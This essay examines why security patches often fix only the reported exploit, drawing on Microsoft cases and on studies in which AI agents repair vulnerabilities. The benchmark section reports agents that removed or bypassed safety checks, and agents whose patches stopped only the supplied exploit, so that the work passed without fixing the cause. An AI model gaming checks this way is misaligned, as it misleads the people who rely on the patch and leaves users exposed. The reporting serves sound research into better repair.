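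JScript is an old scripting engine that Microsoft built into Internet Explorer. Its garbage collector frees memory for reuse when a program no longer needs it. To do this safely, a collector must track every variable that still refers to an object, but JScript's missed some. This allowed use-after-free attacks. An attacker's web page could leave an object referenced only by an untracked variable, trigger a collection, fill the freed memory with chosen data, and then use the variable again.

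Microsoft patched five flaws of this kind in about sixteen months. The CVE numbers are their entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

| Flaw | Patched | What the collector missed | During which operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2018-8653 | December 2018 | the variable `this` | checking an object's prototype |
| CVE-2019-1367 | September 2019 | a function's `arguments` array | sorting a list |
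| CVE-2019-1429 | November 2019 | the same array | sorting, and converting an object to text |
| CVE-2020-0674 | February 2020 | a function's named arguments | sorting a list |
| CVE-2020-0968 | April 2020 | a temporary string | joining two strings |

The original proof of concept still worked after the September 2019 patch, so the patch did not fix even the reported attack. Rerunning the proof of concept would have revealed the problem, so if anything, Microsoft paid too little attention to the concrete attack.

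The November patch repaired only the original flaw and a variant that Ivan Fratric of Project Zero had found, in which the same array went untracked during a different operation. It left a function's named arguments untracked. Stone (2020) explains in *CVE-2020-0674* that the attackers' next exploit was almost exactly the old one, with a named argument in place of the array. The February patch fixed that flaw but missed the temporary strings. Microsoft initially listed the April flaw as exploited, then withdrew the label a day later. Google attributes the exploits for the other four flaws to a single group, which used the same exploitation method each time. Stone (2020) complained that the industry had given these attackers "four chances at the same bug".

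The exploits may not explain why Microsoft focused on one operation at a time, because the general description of the class came first. *CVE-2019-1367* (Stone, Fratric and Lecigne, 2020) dates the discovery of the whole class to January 2018, eleven months before anyone caught an attacker using it. Project Zero had found several examples with a fuzzer, a program that feeds software large numbers of generated inputs, and had published the fuzzer. It could not have found the December 2018 flaw, which used features it did not yet support.

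Finding other bugs in the same class was also hard for people who were looking for them. After the September 2019 exploit, Project Zero manually tried to free function arguments in every JScript callback it knew of. It also ran a fuzzer against a modified engine that crashed as soon as a script touched freed memory. Stone and colleagues list only one variant from this search, the one involving conversion to text. They do not list the variant that uses named arguments, although it is only a tiny change from the known exploit.

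They thought that a comprehensive fix would probably mean rewriting the garbage collector, a lot of work for an engine Microsoft was keeping mainly so that old web pages would run. They proposed instead that Microsoft stop making JScript available by default, which would have broken some of those pages. Microsoft's engineers may have understood the whole class of bugs and still patched one bug at a time because that took less work.

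Haste explains the failure of the September 2019 patch better than the gap in the February 2020 one. Microsoft released the September patch on the 23rd, outside its monthly schedule, and it failed outright. AskWoody's *Worried about the ADV200001 JScript bug?* quotes Mitja Kolsek, whose company 0patch makes small temporary fixes for Windows, as saying that in January 2020 Microsoft judged the attacks limited and held the patch until February's regular release. That patch repaired the reported flaw but still missed the string variant. The extra weeks may have helped Microsoft produce a correct fix but not a broad one, though two patches are too few to establish a pattern.

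### Pointers and offsets in splwow64

The Windows component splwow64, which lets 32-bit programs print on 64-bit machines, had a similar run of patches. Internet Explorer ran web pages in a process with few privileges, but that process could send messages to splwow64, which had more. One type of message let the sender choose the source, destination and size of a memory copy that splwow64 performed. Attackers exploited this flaw in 2019. After Microsoft patched it, attackers exploited the same kind of copy through another message type.

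Microsoft's June 2020 patch replaced raw pointers with offsets, but attackers could choose the offsets too. Project Zero reported this in September with a working trigger, and in January 2021 Microsoft released a patch that checks whether every copy stays inside the message's own buffer. That check limits what an attacker can gain by supplying either pointers or offsets, so it addresses the class of bug, while the earlier patches addressed only a message type and a number format.

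Microsoft released both the June and January patches in response to working exploits. By January, however, it had seen that two forms of the attack did not cover every way to exploit the weakness, and an outside researcher had examined its patch. Either development could explain why the January fix was broader.

### Exploited flaws and ordinary patches

Project Zero's annual reviews are the usual evidence that such cases are common. Stone found that at least 9 of the 18 zero-days detected in the first half of 2022 were variants of flaws that vendors had previously patched, a higher share than the 6 of 24 in 2020. For all of 2022, Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) reports that 17 of 41 were variants, including eight variants of zero-days that attackers had used in the preceding two years.

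Some patched flaws return for reasons other than a narrow fix. Developers fixed a flaw in Apple's browser engine in 2013 and accidentally reintroduced it in 2016, and attackers exploited it in 2022. A Windows flaw called PetitPotam also returned after a patch closed it. Regression tests, which rerun old exploits against new versions, would address these two cases better than broader patches.

The rise from a quarter to about two-fifths is hard to interpret. Google offers four possible reasons: defenders had got better at recognising variants, they had got better at detecting attacks that used them, attackers were using more of them, or patches had got worse. It suspects a mixture. Google also seems to have stopped counting variants. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), its review of the 90 zero-days it tracked in 2025, gives no figure for them.

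Li and Paxson (2017) got a much lower number when they studied ordinary patches. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, they collected fixes for 3,094 publicly recorded flaws in open-source software and searched each project's history for later changes that mentioned the same flaw. They found 682 flaws with more than one change. For 242 of these, all the changes had arrived within a day, which suggested that a developer had split one fix into pieces. They read a random sample of 50 of the other 440 and found that the initial fix had left the flaw partly open in 26. If the same share holds for all 440, about 229 of the 3,094 fixes, or 7 per cent, were incomplete.

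Because the sample was only 50, the true figure could be anywhere from about 5 to 9 per cent through sampling error alone. Other errors lower the estimate, because the search missed any later fix that didn't name the flaw or the earlier patch, and some gaps nobody had yet found. Li and Paxson also estimate that 5 per cent of fixes introduced new errors. The total share of defective security patches is nearer 11 per cent than the 12 per cent that later papers report. Those papers add the two figures, which counts patches with both problems twice, and four of the 50 sampled cases had both.

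Qi and colleagues have a larger and more recent collection, with 641 incomplete fixes among 25,113 flaws, or 2.6 per cent. Their rate is lower partly because they count only cases in which the public record links to more than one patch, and officials seldom add later patches to the record. But their definition is also looser, because it includes fixes that developers completed within a day, which Li and Paxson set aside as harmless. These make up 336 of the 518 incomplete fixes for which Qi and colleagues give an interval.

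Between 3 and 9 per cent of patches are known to have been incomplete, while variants made up 25 to 50 per cent of detected zero-days. These figures are compatible because attackers choose which flaws to exploit. Suppose vendors patch 1,000 flaws but leave 70 of them partly open, and attackers then exploit 20 flaws in a year, eight from those 70 and twelve entirely new. Variants account for 40 per cent of the exploits even though 93 per cent of the patches were complete. Beer expects attackers to favour variants, since reviving a known flaw takes less work than finding a new one.

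The two kinds of study also cover different things. Li and Paxson looked only at open-source projects, whereas much of Project Zero's list concerns Windows and Apple's systems. Project Zero also counts the same mistake in a different company's product as a variant, even though no one's patch was incomplete. Its list includes only zero-days that someone caught. Stone warned in the review of 2019 that the sample was too biased for firm conclusions, because defenders more easily detect familiar kinds of attack on heavily monitored products. Variants of known exploits are especially familiar, so they may make up a smaller share of all zero-days than of those on the list.

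### SharePoint and Windows shortcuts

Attackers have continued to benefit from partial fixes. In May 2025 a researcher at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin broke into SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing server, by combining two flaws, one that bypassed the login and one that allowed the researcher to run code. Microsoft patched both on 8 July. On 19 July it warned that attackers were breaking into customers' servers through flaws that the July update had only partly addressed. Over the next two days it began releasing emergency updates that it described as more robust. The attacks became known as ToolShell.

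The partial fix doesn't explain every break-in. Microsoft later traced the earliest attempts to 7 July, the day before it released any patch, and some organisations would have been slow to install even a perfect one. Microsoft's account also does not establish why the July fix fell short. After Microsoft patched another serious SharePoint flaw in February 2019, a researcher pointed out that attackers could easily get around that fix too, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Looking Back at the Impact of CVE-2019-0604* (2019).

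In December 2025, APT28, a hacking group linked to Russia, used a Windows flaw to attack targets in Ukraine and the European Union with a malicious shortcut file. The shortcut posed as a Control Panel item whose program was stored on the attackers' server. When the victim opened it, Windows downloaded and ran the program without running SmartScreen, the feature that checks whether software is trustworthy. Microsoft's February 2026 patch added the missing check just before the program runs.

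*A Shortcut to Coercion* (Dahan, 2026) reports that when the security company Akamai tested the patched version, SmartScreen blocked the program, but the victim's computer still logged in to the attackers' server. Just opening the folder that held the shortcut caused this, because Windows looked for the program at the address in the shortcut to find its icon. Contacting the server made Windows send a scrambled form of the user's password, which an attacker can try to crack or pass on to another system. Microsoft fixed this separately in April as CVE-2026-32202.

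Whether the February patch was narrow depends on how the class is defined. The patch may well have covered every way of running a program from a shortcut without a trust check, but it left open the most convenient way for a shortcut to make Windows contact a stranger's server. The February advisory concerned running code, so Microsoft's engineers had some reason to choose the first, smaller class.

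In this case, testers could have found the gap without inventing a variant, because the attackers' original file still triggered the login. But they would have had to watch the network as well as check whether the malicious program ran. SecurityWeek's *Incomplete Windows Patch Opens Door to Zero-Click Attacks* (2026) reports that Microsoft's advisory marks the leftover flaw as exploited but gives no details. The December file would have triggered both flaws, so the label doesn't prove that anybody exploited the gap after February.

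### A quick patch first

Vendors can reasonably defend narrow patches on the grounds that people are under attack now and a thorough fix takes time. In 2023, the developers of Chamilo, a teaching platform, learned that attackers could upload files and run them on the server. They first blocked direct access to the upload folders. Sixteen days later they released a proper fix that makes dangerous files harmless when they are uploaded. Qi and colleagues, who describe the case, add that a stopgap is also less likely to disrupt the rest of the program.

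This order makes sense if the narrow patch doesn't delay the broad fix too long. In an invented example, an exploit harms 100 people a week and a broad fix takes eight weeks, so waiting for it means 800 victims. A narrow patch takes one week, and attackers need another four to find a variant. If the broad fix still arrives in week eight, there are 100 victims before the narrow patch and 300 after the variant appears, or 400 in all. But if the narrow patch reduces the urgency and the broad fix slips to week 26, the total is 2,200. Such a delay is realistic, since the median gap between an incomplete fix and its successor was about six months in Li and Paxson's sample.

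The result also depends on how quickly attackers find the variant. They can learn where to look from the patch, which anyone can read in an open-source project, sometimes weeks before users receive the update. Akamai used an AI tool to analyze Microsoft's February update and work out what the flaw had been and how the patch addressed it. Attackers can do the same, and Charrier and colleagues expect AI to shorten the time attackers need to develop exploits. If the four weeks in the example shrink to one, the narrow patch saves only 100 victims.

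Broad fixes have their own risks. Chrome's second patch for the JavaScript loop flaw that Glazunov had revived was deliberately cautious and abandoned the optimisation whenever the step could be infinite. But the patch introduced a new vulnerability that gave attackers more options than the old one. A vendor that always waited for the broadest possible fix would sometimes take longer to release a worse patch.

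Blocking a known attack outside the product can protect customers while the vendor works on a patch, but the flaw still has to be fixed. Trend Micro protected customers of its network filters against the 2019 SharePoint flaw 67 days before Microsoft released its patch. Such filters remain useful long after a patch because attackers keep trying old exploits. Zero Day Initiative recorded the first public attacks that April and a sharp increase in October, eight months after the patch.

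### The missing comparison

No vendor in these cases fixed the same flaw twice, once from an exploit and once from a general description. Every narrow Microsoft fix described here followed a working attack, but so did the broader fix to splwow64 and the search that found five more flaws in the Pixel's graphics driver. JScript comes closest to a test, because a description of the class was available before the attacks began, and Microsoft still patched the flaws individually. That counts against the idea that engineers would have fixed the class if they had been told about it, but the comparison is imperfect because Project Zero's early reports also contained specific examples.

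Researchers could make a rough comparison by sorting existing records, such as Li and Paxson's collection, by whether the original report included a proof of concept, then checking which group needed more second fixes. The result would be hard to trust. Reporters are more likely to supply an exploit for a flaw that is easy to trigger, and such flaws may be easier or harder to fix than the rest. Researchers also scrutinize patches for well-known exploits more closely, so they would find more of the gaps in that group even if both groups had equally many.

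## Experiments in which AI agents repair vulnerabilities from an exploit

An AI agent here is a language model that can read a project's files, edit them and run commands. It starts each attempt with no memory of the last, so researchers can have it repair the same flaw twice, once with a working exploit and once without. Two teams have made this comparison, which vendors' records lack. Other teams gave every agent an exploit and studied how the patches failed.

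### Three ways to repair 101 flaws

Iranmanesh and colleagues collected 101 publicly recorded flaws, 60 in Java projects and 41 in C or C++ projects. For each flaw, they gave the repairing agent the vulnerable source code and a finding that stated the type of weakness, the relevant lines of code and, where available, the route an attacker's input takes to reach them. They withheld the official fix and any published exploit, and turned off web access. In the main experiment, all the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic.

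In the *description-only* arm, the agent wrote a patch from the finding in a single pass.

In the *exploit* arm, a second agent had up to three attempts to turn the finding into a working exploit. An exploit counted as working only if running it against the vulnerable program produced the harmful effect. The repairing agent, which could see the exploit, then wrote a patch, and the system reran the exploit. If the exploit still worked, the repairing agent could correct the patch up to twice.

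In the *repeated-attack* arm, the attacking agent then received the patched program and looked for a different exploit of the same weakness. If it found one, the repairing agent had to block that too, and the cycle repeated for up to four rounds. Each new patch had to block all the earlier exploits as well as the newest one. Safeguards stopped the attacker from weakening the program and the repairer from deleting the exploits.

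Two reviewers checked each patch for side effects, such as disabled tests or lost functions, without knowing which arm it came from. The researchers then ran held-out attacks written by people. Of these, 324 used paths that the official fix closes. Another 66, covering 40 of the flaws, used paths the official fix leaves open. An arm scored zero on any flaw for which it delivered no acceptable patch. The table gives average coverage per flaw.

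| Arm | Paths the official fix closes | Paths the official fix leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 78.1% | 42.1% |
| Exploit | 80.9% | 47.1% |
| Repeated attack | 84.7% | 62.5% |

### What the exploit added

Coverage was slightly higher in the exploit arm, but it should have been lower if seeing an exploit made agents repair only that exploit. The difference is too small to rule out chance. If the exploit had no effect, differences at least this large would still appear about 29 per cent of the time on the first measure and half the time on the second.

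The scoring understates how useful the exploit would be to a vendor, because a flaw with no acceptable patch scores zero. The exploit arm had three such flaws. The attacking agent never produced a working exploit for two of them, and the reviewers rejected the patch for the third. The description-only arm had closed every held-out path of the first kind on two of these three flaws, so the zeros lowered the exploit arm's result relative to it. On the other 98 flaws, the exploit improved coverage of those paths in ten cases, reduced it in one and made no difference in 87. The average gain on those 98 is nearly five percentage points.

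The result for the 98 flaws is closer to the situation of a vendor who receives a working exploit from a researcher, because that vendor doesn't have to build one. But leaving out failures after the fact makes this a weaker test than the planned one. Agents in the exploit arm also had extra chances to correct their patches, which may explain some of the gain.

Only one case got worse when the agent had an exploit. It was CVE-2018-17297, a zip slip in the Java library Hutool, like the flaw in plexus-utils. Without an exploit, the agent's patch blocked four of the five held-out attacks that the official fix stops and both of the attacks that the official fix misses. With an exploit, it blocked one of the five and one of the two. Iranmanesh and colleagues attribute this to anchoring. In their account, the agent with the exploit repaired the path that the exploit used, while the agent without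 one repaired a broader set of paths.

The attacking agent then failed to find a bypass, although at least four paths were still open, so the repeated attacks did not correct the mistake. The attacker may have looked in the same place as the repairer because it had also seen the first exploit.

The library zip4j had the same type of flaw, and there the agent with an exploit wrote the broader patch. It blocked all five held-out attacks, including two that the official fix misses. The agent working from the description blocked two of the three that the official fix stops and one of the two that the fix misses. An agent can write different patches on different attempts, so one repair of each kind is not enough to show that the exploit caused either result. Anchoring on an exploit may well happen, but it was rare in this experiment and did not lower the average.

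The experiment compares a specific description with the same description plus an exploit. It can't show whether concrete information narrows fixes, because even the agents given only the description knew the type of weakness and usually where to look. A defender told only that "this program unpacks archives unsafely somewhere" might search every place where the program unpacks archives, or might miss the flaw altogether.

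### Attacking the patch again

In 41 of the 101 runs, the attacking agent found at least one working bypass after the patch had blocked the original exploit. A vendor who reran only that exploit would have accepted all 41 patches. The agent found 68 bypasses in total, one in each of 26 runs and two to four in each of the other 15.

These figures show that narrow patches were common, but not that the exploit caused them. The researchers did not attack the description-only patches in the same way, so the bypass rate for those patches is unknown. The 41 per cent figure may also be too high, because the system rejected only exact repeats of an earlier attack.

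Requiring agents to block the bypasses made the patches broader. Patches covered more of the paths that the official fix closes for ten flaws (p = 0.002) and more of the remaining paths for seven (p = 0.016). Neither measure fell for any flaw. Most of the benefit came in the first two rounds, although the attacker kept finding bypasses in about half of the few runs that went further. After the whole procedure, 25 of the 101 flaws still had no accepted patch or had at least one open held-out path that the official fix closes.

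The repeated attacks broadened the patches by giving the agent more concrete examples. People in the analogy experiments similarly benefited from comparing two stories. Unlike an arbitrary second example, though, each extra exploit had defeated the current patch, so it showed the agent exactly where the patch's boundary was wrong. This approach also cost more, averaging $2.09 per flaw against $0.45 for the description-only arm.

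Iranmanesh and colleagues ran the full procedure with three other models and found bypasses in 31 to 47 per cent of runs. But they tested only Haiku in all three arms, so the separate effect of the exploit on a stronger model is unknown.

### Readable and unreadable exploits

In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) ran a second comparison, using Claude Sonnet 4.0. They gave an agent 62 flaws in Go programs and 25 in C or C++ programs, each with and without an exploit. They checked whether each patch stopped the exploit and whether it passed the *developers' tests*, which a project's maintainers added with the official fix to check that the program behaves correctly on inputs close to the flaw.

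When the agents could see the exploit, the share of Go patches that stopped it rose from 69.4 to 95.2 per cent (16 more patches), but the share that passed the developers' tests rose only from 41.9 to 48.4 per cent (four more). The number of patches that stopped the exploit but failed the developers' tests therefore rose from about 17 to 29.

When agents were shown the exploit, the number of patches that passed the developers' tests rose. Among patches that stopped the exploit, the share that failed those tests also rose, from about 40 to 49 per cent. This is probably because the exploit mostly turned patches that achieved nothing into patches that stopped one attack, rather than making patches worse.

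For C and C++, 92 per cent of patches stopped the exploit and 36 per cent passed the developers' tests, whether or not the agents were given the exploit. Le and colleagues attribute the difference from Go to what the exploits reveal. A Go exploit was a short program that showed which function to call and with what values. Most of the C and C++ exploits were binary or text files that crashed the program without showing why, and the agents already had a crash report that located the failure. How much a concrete exploit helps seems to depend on whether the repairer can learn anything from it. However, each condition ran only once, so a difference of four Go patches could be chance.

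The researchers also tested three Claude models on all 112 flaws in their collection without giving them the exploits. The newest, Opus 4.7, stopped the exploit in 90.2 per cent of cases, but about a third of those patches failed the developers' tests. For Sonnet 4.0 the figure was 44 per cent. Agents therefore write many inadequate patches even without seeing an exploit. However, the models did see bug reports, some with crash traces, so they still had some concrete evidence.

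### Surviving holes and broken features

In *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested three repair systems, each with two models, on 209 flaws in C and C++ projects. They ran each combination five times per flaw. Of the resulting patches, 2,952 stopped the exploit and passed the project's existing tests, but 1,250 of those (42 per cent) failed the tests that the developers had added. Failing these added tests doesn't always mean that an attacker can still exploit the flaw.

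One flaw was in PHP's `range` function, which lists the values between two endpoints. PHP gives each data type a number, including 5 for a decimal number, 6 for a string and 7 for an array. To decide whether both endpoints were strings, the code added their type numbers and checked whether the total was at least 12. But the type numbers for a decimal number and an array also add up to 12, so PHP could treat the decimal number as a string and crash.

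The developers replaced the sum with a separate check of each endpoint. A repair system instead added an error message for any non-string that reached the string-handling code. Both patches stopped the crash and passed PHP's existing tests. But PHP is supposed to accept a mix of numbers and strings, so `range(9.9, '0')` should count down from 9.9 to 0.9. The repair system's patch rejects this call and fails the developers' test.

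That patch isn't narrow, because it guards the place where the crash happened against every non-string, but it is a bad patch because it also blocks legitimate use. Yu and colleagues classed 54 per cent of the failures as broken specifications like this one. In another 41 per cent, the patch changed a different function from the one the developers changed, which the researchers counted as missing the root cause. The rest mainly involved poor coding practice.

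About 17 per cent of the 2,952 patches that had looked successful would be narrow fixes if every patch that missed the root cause had left a hole. The share could be lower, because Yu and colleagues did not attack the patches with variants, or higher, because the developers' tests miss some bad patches. About a tenth of the patches that passed those tests had bypassed a safety check, for instance by deleting it, without correcting the underlying mistake.

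Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, measured separately whether patches left security holes and whether they broke features. They gave 11 agents 213 flaws in C and C++ programs, each with a working exploit and crash report. To test security, they used fuzzers to generate other inputs that triggered the same flaw. To test behaviour, they compared each patched program with a correctly repaired one on harmless inputs and ran the project's own tests.

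On average, the 11 agents stopped the supplied exploit in 83.1 per cent of cases but passed all the tests in only 45.3 per cent. About 66 per cent of patches stopped every crashing input, so roughly a fifth of those that stopped the supplied exploit failed on a variant (about a sixth for the best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol). These failures account for less than half of the gap between stopping the exploit and passing all the tests. Most of the rest came from patches that changed what the program did with harmless inputs.

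These are the most direct estimates of narrowness among the benchmark studies, but the flaws were not a random sample. Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose correct repair was away from the crash site, which makes a patch at the crash site more likely to fail. On the other hand, the fuzzers found most of their variants by starting from the supplied exploit, so the tests may have missed attacks less similar to it. In a manual review, about 7 per cent of the Codex patches that passed every check still left part of the root cause in place.

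### One exploit as guide and acceptance test

The agents in PatchBench had instructions to find the root cause and keep the program working correctly. But the command they had for checking a repair only reran the supplied exploit, so they used the same exploit to work out what to fix and to decide when they had finished.

A flaw in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language, shows how a patch can pass such a check. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into an array. In one kind of assignment it miscounted and left 15 arguments unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the compiled program then mistook the first argument for an array and read memory it shouldn't have. The official fix corrected the count in the compiler. An agent instead added code at the point of the crash to test whether the first argument was an array.

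The agent's new check stopped the supplied exploit, which assigned to part of a string, but left the compiler's mistake in place. A similar assignment to part of an array still read the wrong memory, because it went through a different routine. The check also passed if the first argument happened to be an array, and the program then silently used the wrong values.

Agents often made repairs near the crash. In an older set of flaws, Shen and colleagues looked at 92 cases where the official fix changed none of the functions listed in the crash report. In 64 per cent of them, Codex stopped the exploit with a patch that changed a listed function. In PatchBench, 41 of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the exploit but failed further tests were incomplete local checks. This looks like fixation on the details of the attack and is some of the best evidence for that explanation. But every agent had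 both the crash report and the exploit-based check, so the results can't show which of them led agents to make repairs near the crash.

When Shen and colleagues raised the spending limit from $5 to $25 per flaw, the share that Codex solved rose only from 59.2 to 61.5 per cent, so a shortage of money explains few of Codex's failures. The small gain also makes it less likely that the repeated attacks in the experiment by Iranmanesh and colleagues helped only by giving the agents more computing time, though the two studies used different flaws and models.

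Other repair systems show that blocking one exploit is weak evidence that a patch fixes the whole flaw. Iranmanesh and colleagues tested LoopRepair, which accepts a patch once it stops a single crashing input. LoopRepair accepted patches for 30 of 40 flaws, but only 10 of the 39 flaws that could be scored had a patch that blocked every held-out path closed by the official fix.

The same shortcut can mislead people who build vulnerability datasets. ARVO, a widely used one, listed a change to the Skia graphics library as the fix for a memory overflow. The exploit stopped working after that change, but the change had only altered how the test program interpreted its input, and the overflow remained.

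None of these experiments fully separates the effect of seeing an exploit from the effect of having to stop it. In the exploit arm run by Iranmanesh and colleagues, agents did both. Le and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of seeing alone, since their agents could run the exploit but no automatic check made them revise a patch that failed. None of the experiments tested agents that never saw the exploit but had to keep revising their patch until it stopped the exploit.

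### Correct and incorrect guidance

An exploit is limited evidence, but one that runs at least proves that a flaw exists, whereas a written diagnosis can be wrong. The password-manager company 1Password tested how a wrong diagnosis affects repairs in *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026). Its researchers chose six recently disclosed flaws that needed changes in several places, and had ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 try to repair them with different prompts. They excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked for the official patch, leaving 6,080.

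Of the patches, 26.0 per cent were clean fixes, which removed the vulnerability without harmful side effects. Another 20.1 per cent removed it but changed unrelated behaviour, and the rest left the vulnerability open, added a new one or did both. The share of clean fixes rose to 31 per cent with carefully checked information about the vulnerability and how to fix it, and fell to 15 per cent with wrong information about the cause or the remedy.

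More than a third of the patches that removed the vulnerability were fragile, meaning they blocked the route to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, user input could reach a component that evaluates expressions and can run code. Both models often added a filter that neutralised certain characters in the input. A sturdier fix replaces the component with a restricted one, which is safe even if an attacker finds characters the filter missed. A fragile patch works only if the defender thought of every dangerous input. It isn't necessarily narrow, since the filter may cover them all.

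The flyingpenguin blog post *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* disputes the study's headline but accepts that the models patched the path in the proof of concept and missed a parallel path to the same flaw. It gives a fix rate of 65.0 per cent with correct guidance and 15.2 per cent with wrong guidance. The 65.0 per cent figure is far above 1Password's 31 per cent, perhaps because it includes fixes that changed other behaviour. 1Password updated its paper in October 2026 and has added that its constraints, including default tool settings and cost limits, may have held the models back.

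The study is therefore better evidence that wrong guidance does damage than for any particular success rate. CyberScoop quotes the researchers as finding that the models "often addressed only a subset of vulnerable code paths". 1Password breaks down its results by the accuracy of the guidance, not by whether the prompt included an exploit, so exploits may or may not have caused these partial fixes. More detailed prompts seem to have improved the results overall, according to eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*. An organisation that replaced exploits with general descriptions would need to be confident that the descriptions were right.

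### From AI agents to human engineers

These results apply fairly directly to companies that let AI agents write their patches, though newer models may do better. They apply less directly to human engineers, although the official fixes for 40 of the 101 flaws that Iranmanesh and colleagues collected also left at least one attack path open. The similarity between that number and the 41 runs in which an agent's patch could be bypassed is partly coincidence. People looked for the gaps in the official fixes, while an AI agent looked for gaps in the agents' patches, and some of the gaps in the 40 official fixes may fall outside what the original report covered.

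Agents may also write narrow patches because of how they are trained, a cause that doesn't apply to human engineers. Le and colleagues warn that developers increasingly train models on repair attempts that passed a test. If the test only reruns an exploit, the training rewards patches that stop that exploit.

Agents can also remember old fixes. On the older set of flaws that Shen and colleagues examined, about a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled the official ones. The resemblance almost disappeared when they moved the flaws into newer, altered code for PatchBench. An agent that remembered an official fix would appear to have judged well how far to extend the repair. Iranmanesh and colleagues used public flaws in their original code, so memory may have raised the scores in all three arms. Memory could also have hidden an effect of the exploit, if agents that already knew the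 fix paid little attention to the evidence.

Maintainers know what their program is meant to do, so they are probably less likely than an agent to break a feature like PHP's mixed endpoints. They also work with colleagues who review the patch and, sometimes, with the person who reported the flaw. But they have deadlines, and the small benefit that agents got from a larger budget is weak evidence of what an engineer would do with another week.

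Repeating the experiment with engineers would be difficult because an engineer can't repair the same flaw twice as if it were new. Researchers would have to compare different people, whose skills vary. The exploit changed coverage of the paths closed by the official fix in only 11 of the 98 flaws for which the exploit arm produced an accepted patch. If its effect on people is similarly uncommon, a study with a few dozen engineers would probably miss it.

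## What organisations do with red-team findings

Organisations have had people break into their own computers since at least the 1970s, when the US military called such groups tiger teams. Each break-in gives defenders a concrete attack to study, but critics complained that defenders closed only the holes the team had used, and that the next team got in anyway. They called this "penetrate and patch".

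### The tiger teams

In *Computer Security*, Schell (1979) describes break-ins he took part in as an Air Force officer. The team worked as an ordinary user with limited access and tried to reach information that user shouldn't see. It found serious weaknesses every time, within hours or days.

One target was GCOS, an operating system that the Pentagon used for secret work. To check a password, GCOS copied part of the password list into memory and left it there, where a user could print it. An organisation that handled intelligence data then put considerable effort into fixing essentially the same system, but the team easily got around the fixes.

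Another target, Multics, had the best security design the team had seen. Multics checked whether a user was allowed to make a request and then carried it out, but the user could change the request in between. Honeywell, the manufacturer, produced a new version that fixed every implementation flaw the team had reported. The team broke into that version too, through a flaw that the fixes had introduced.

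The hole used in the second Multics break-in was new, so the break-in doesn't show that Honeywell's fixes were narrow. Schell attributed holes to oversights in difficult design work, not to concrete attacks, so he thought repairs would contain oversights too. New testers also tended to find new holes, even after earlier teams had found all they could. Schell wanted the military to build systems around a *security kernel*, a small program that controls all access to information and whose design can be proved secure. He used his examples to argue for this, so they may not be typical.

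### The flaw hypothesis methodology

Weissman (1995), in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, agrees that patching holes as testers find them is a losing strategy, because the vendor has to fix every flaw and an attacker needs only one. But Weissman had also developed the *flaw hypothesis methodology*, a way of testing that starts from specific suspected flaws and works towards classes. The first Multics flaw can illustrate its four stages.

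1. Flaw generation. The team studies the system's design and lists possible flaws. Past flaws in similar systems are among the best sources of ideas. Here, someone might suspect that a user can change a request after Multics has checked it.
2. Flaw confirmation. The team ranks the suspected flaws by how likely they are and how much damage they could do. It checks most of them by reading code and documents. Live tests are expensive, but they suit flaws that depend on timing, as this one does.
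3. Flaw generalisation. The team asks why the flaw exists and where else the same cause might operate. The Multics flaw belongs to a class called *time-of-check-to-time-of-use*, in which a program checks a value and uses it later, after somebody has had a chance to alter it. The team can now look for other places where the system does this.
4. Flaw elimination. The team recommends repairs, or outside controls for flaws that the vendor can't practically repair. For this class, designers can keep the checked values out of memory that users can change, or prevent interruptions between the check and the use. After the repairs, the team repeats the whole test, which might have caught the hole that Honeywell's corrections introduced.

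Weissman credits the generalisation stage with discovering several classic types of flaw, including this one. He also cites a 1975 test of IBM's VS2 operating system, reported by Richard Linde, in which the testers traced a simple coding error to a library macro, a piece of code that programmers reuse in many places. The error appeared wherever the macro did, so patching only the first copy would have left the others open.

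According to Weissman, a team of four working for six months on a weakly protected system typically suspects about 1,000 flaws, assesses the 400 most important and confirms 50 to 100. These figures don't measure how broad the resulting fixes are, but the method shows that defenders can start from concrete attacks without addressing only those attacks.

UC Davis still teaches this method. The slides for its course *ECS 235A, Computer and Information Security* (2025) tell students that a test is useful for its documentation and conclusions, not for whether the testers got in. They include generalisation as a step but mark elimination as "usually not included", so the testers who identify a flaw's class often hand a report to someone else, who decides what to fix.

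### What auditors found afterwards

An organisation can waste a red team's finding by leaving the flaw unfixed, fixing it only where the team found it, or fixing it without establishing the cause. When the same attack succeeds twice, an observer could easily mistake a flaw that was never fixed for one that was fixed too narrowly.

In 2020 the US Defense Department's inspector general (DoD OIG) published a follow-up audit on vulnerabilities that the department's own cyber red teams had reported. The audit's online listing shows four recommendations as still open. One is for the commander of US Southern Command to rank every unmitigated vulnerability in the red teams' reports by risk, deal with the high-risk ones immediately and put any that must wait into a plan with milestones. The command was presumably not doing this when the auditors recommended it. It may have done the work since then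 without yet satisfying the auditors, which would also leave the recommendation open.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Aviation Security* (2019) examines tests in which undercover staff of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tried to get guns, simulated bombs and other threats past airport screening. The auditors watched 26 tests at five airports, compared detection rates from about 15,600 tests and interviewed the TSA's security directors at ten airports.

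In 2015 the TSA set up a process for dealing with system-wide vulnerabilities, and one of its testing offices submitted nine. By September 2018 the process had resolved none of them. The agency had closed one after two years because the responsible office had changed its policy separately. The other eight had been in progress for four months to two and a half years, and three had waited four to seven months for anyone to take charge of them.

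Officials blamed staff changes, new leadership and the number of offices involved, and said they had introduced interim measures for some of the vulnerabilities. None of these reasons concerns how vividly the testers described the problem. The sample is also small, with only nine vulnerabilities, three of which involved checkpoint or baggage screening. GAO told Congress that the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the TSA, later added deadlines to the process.

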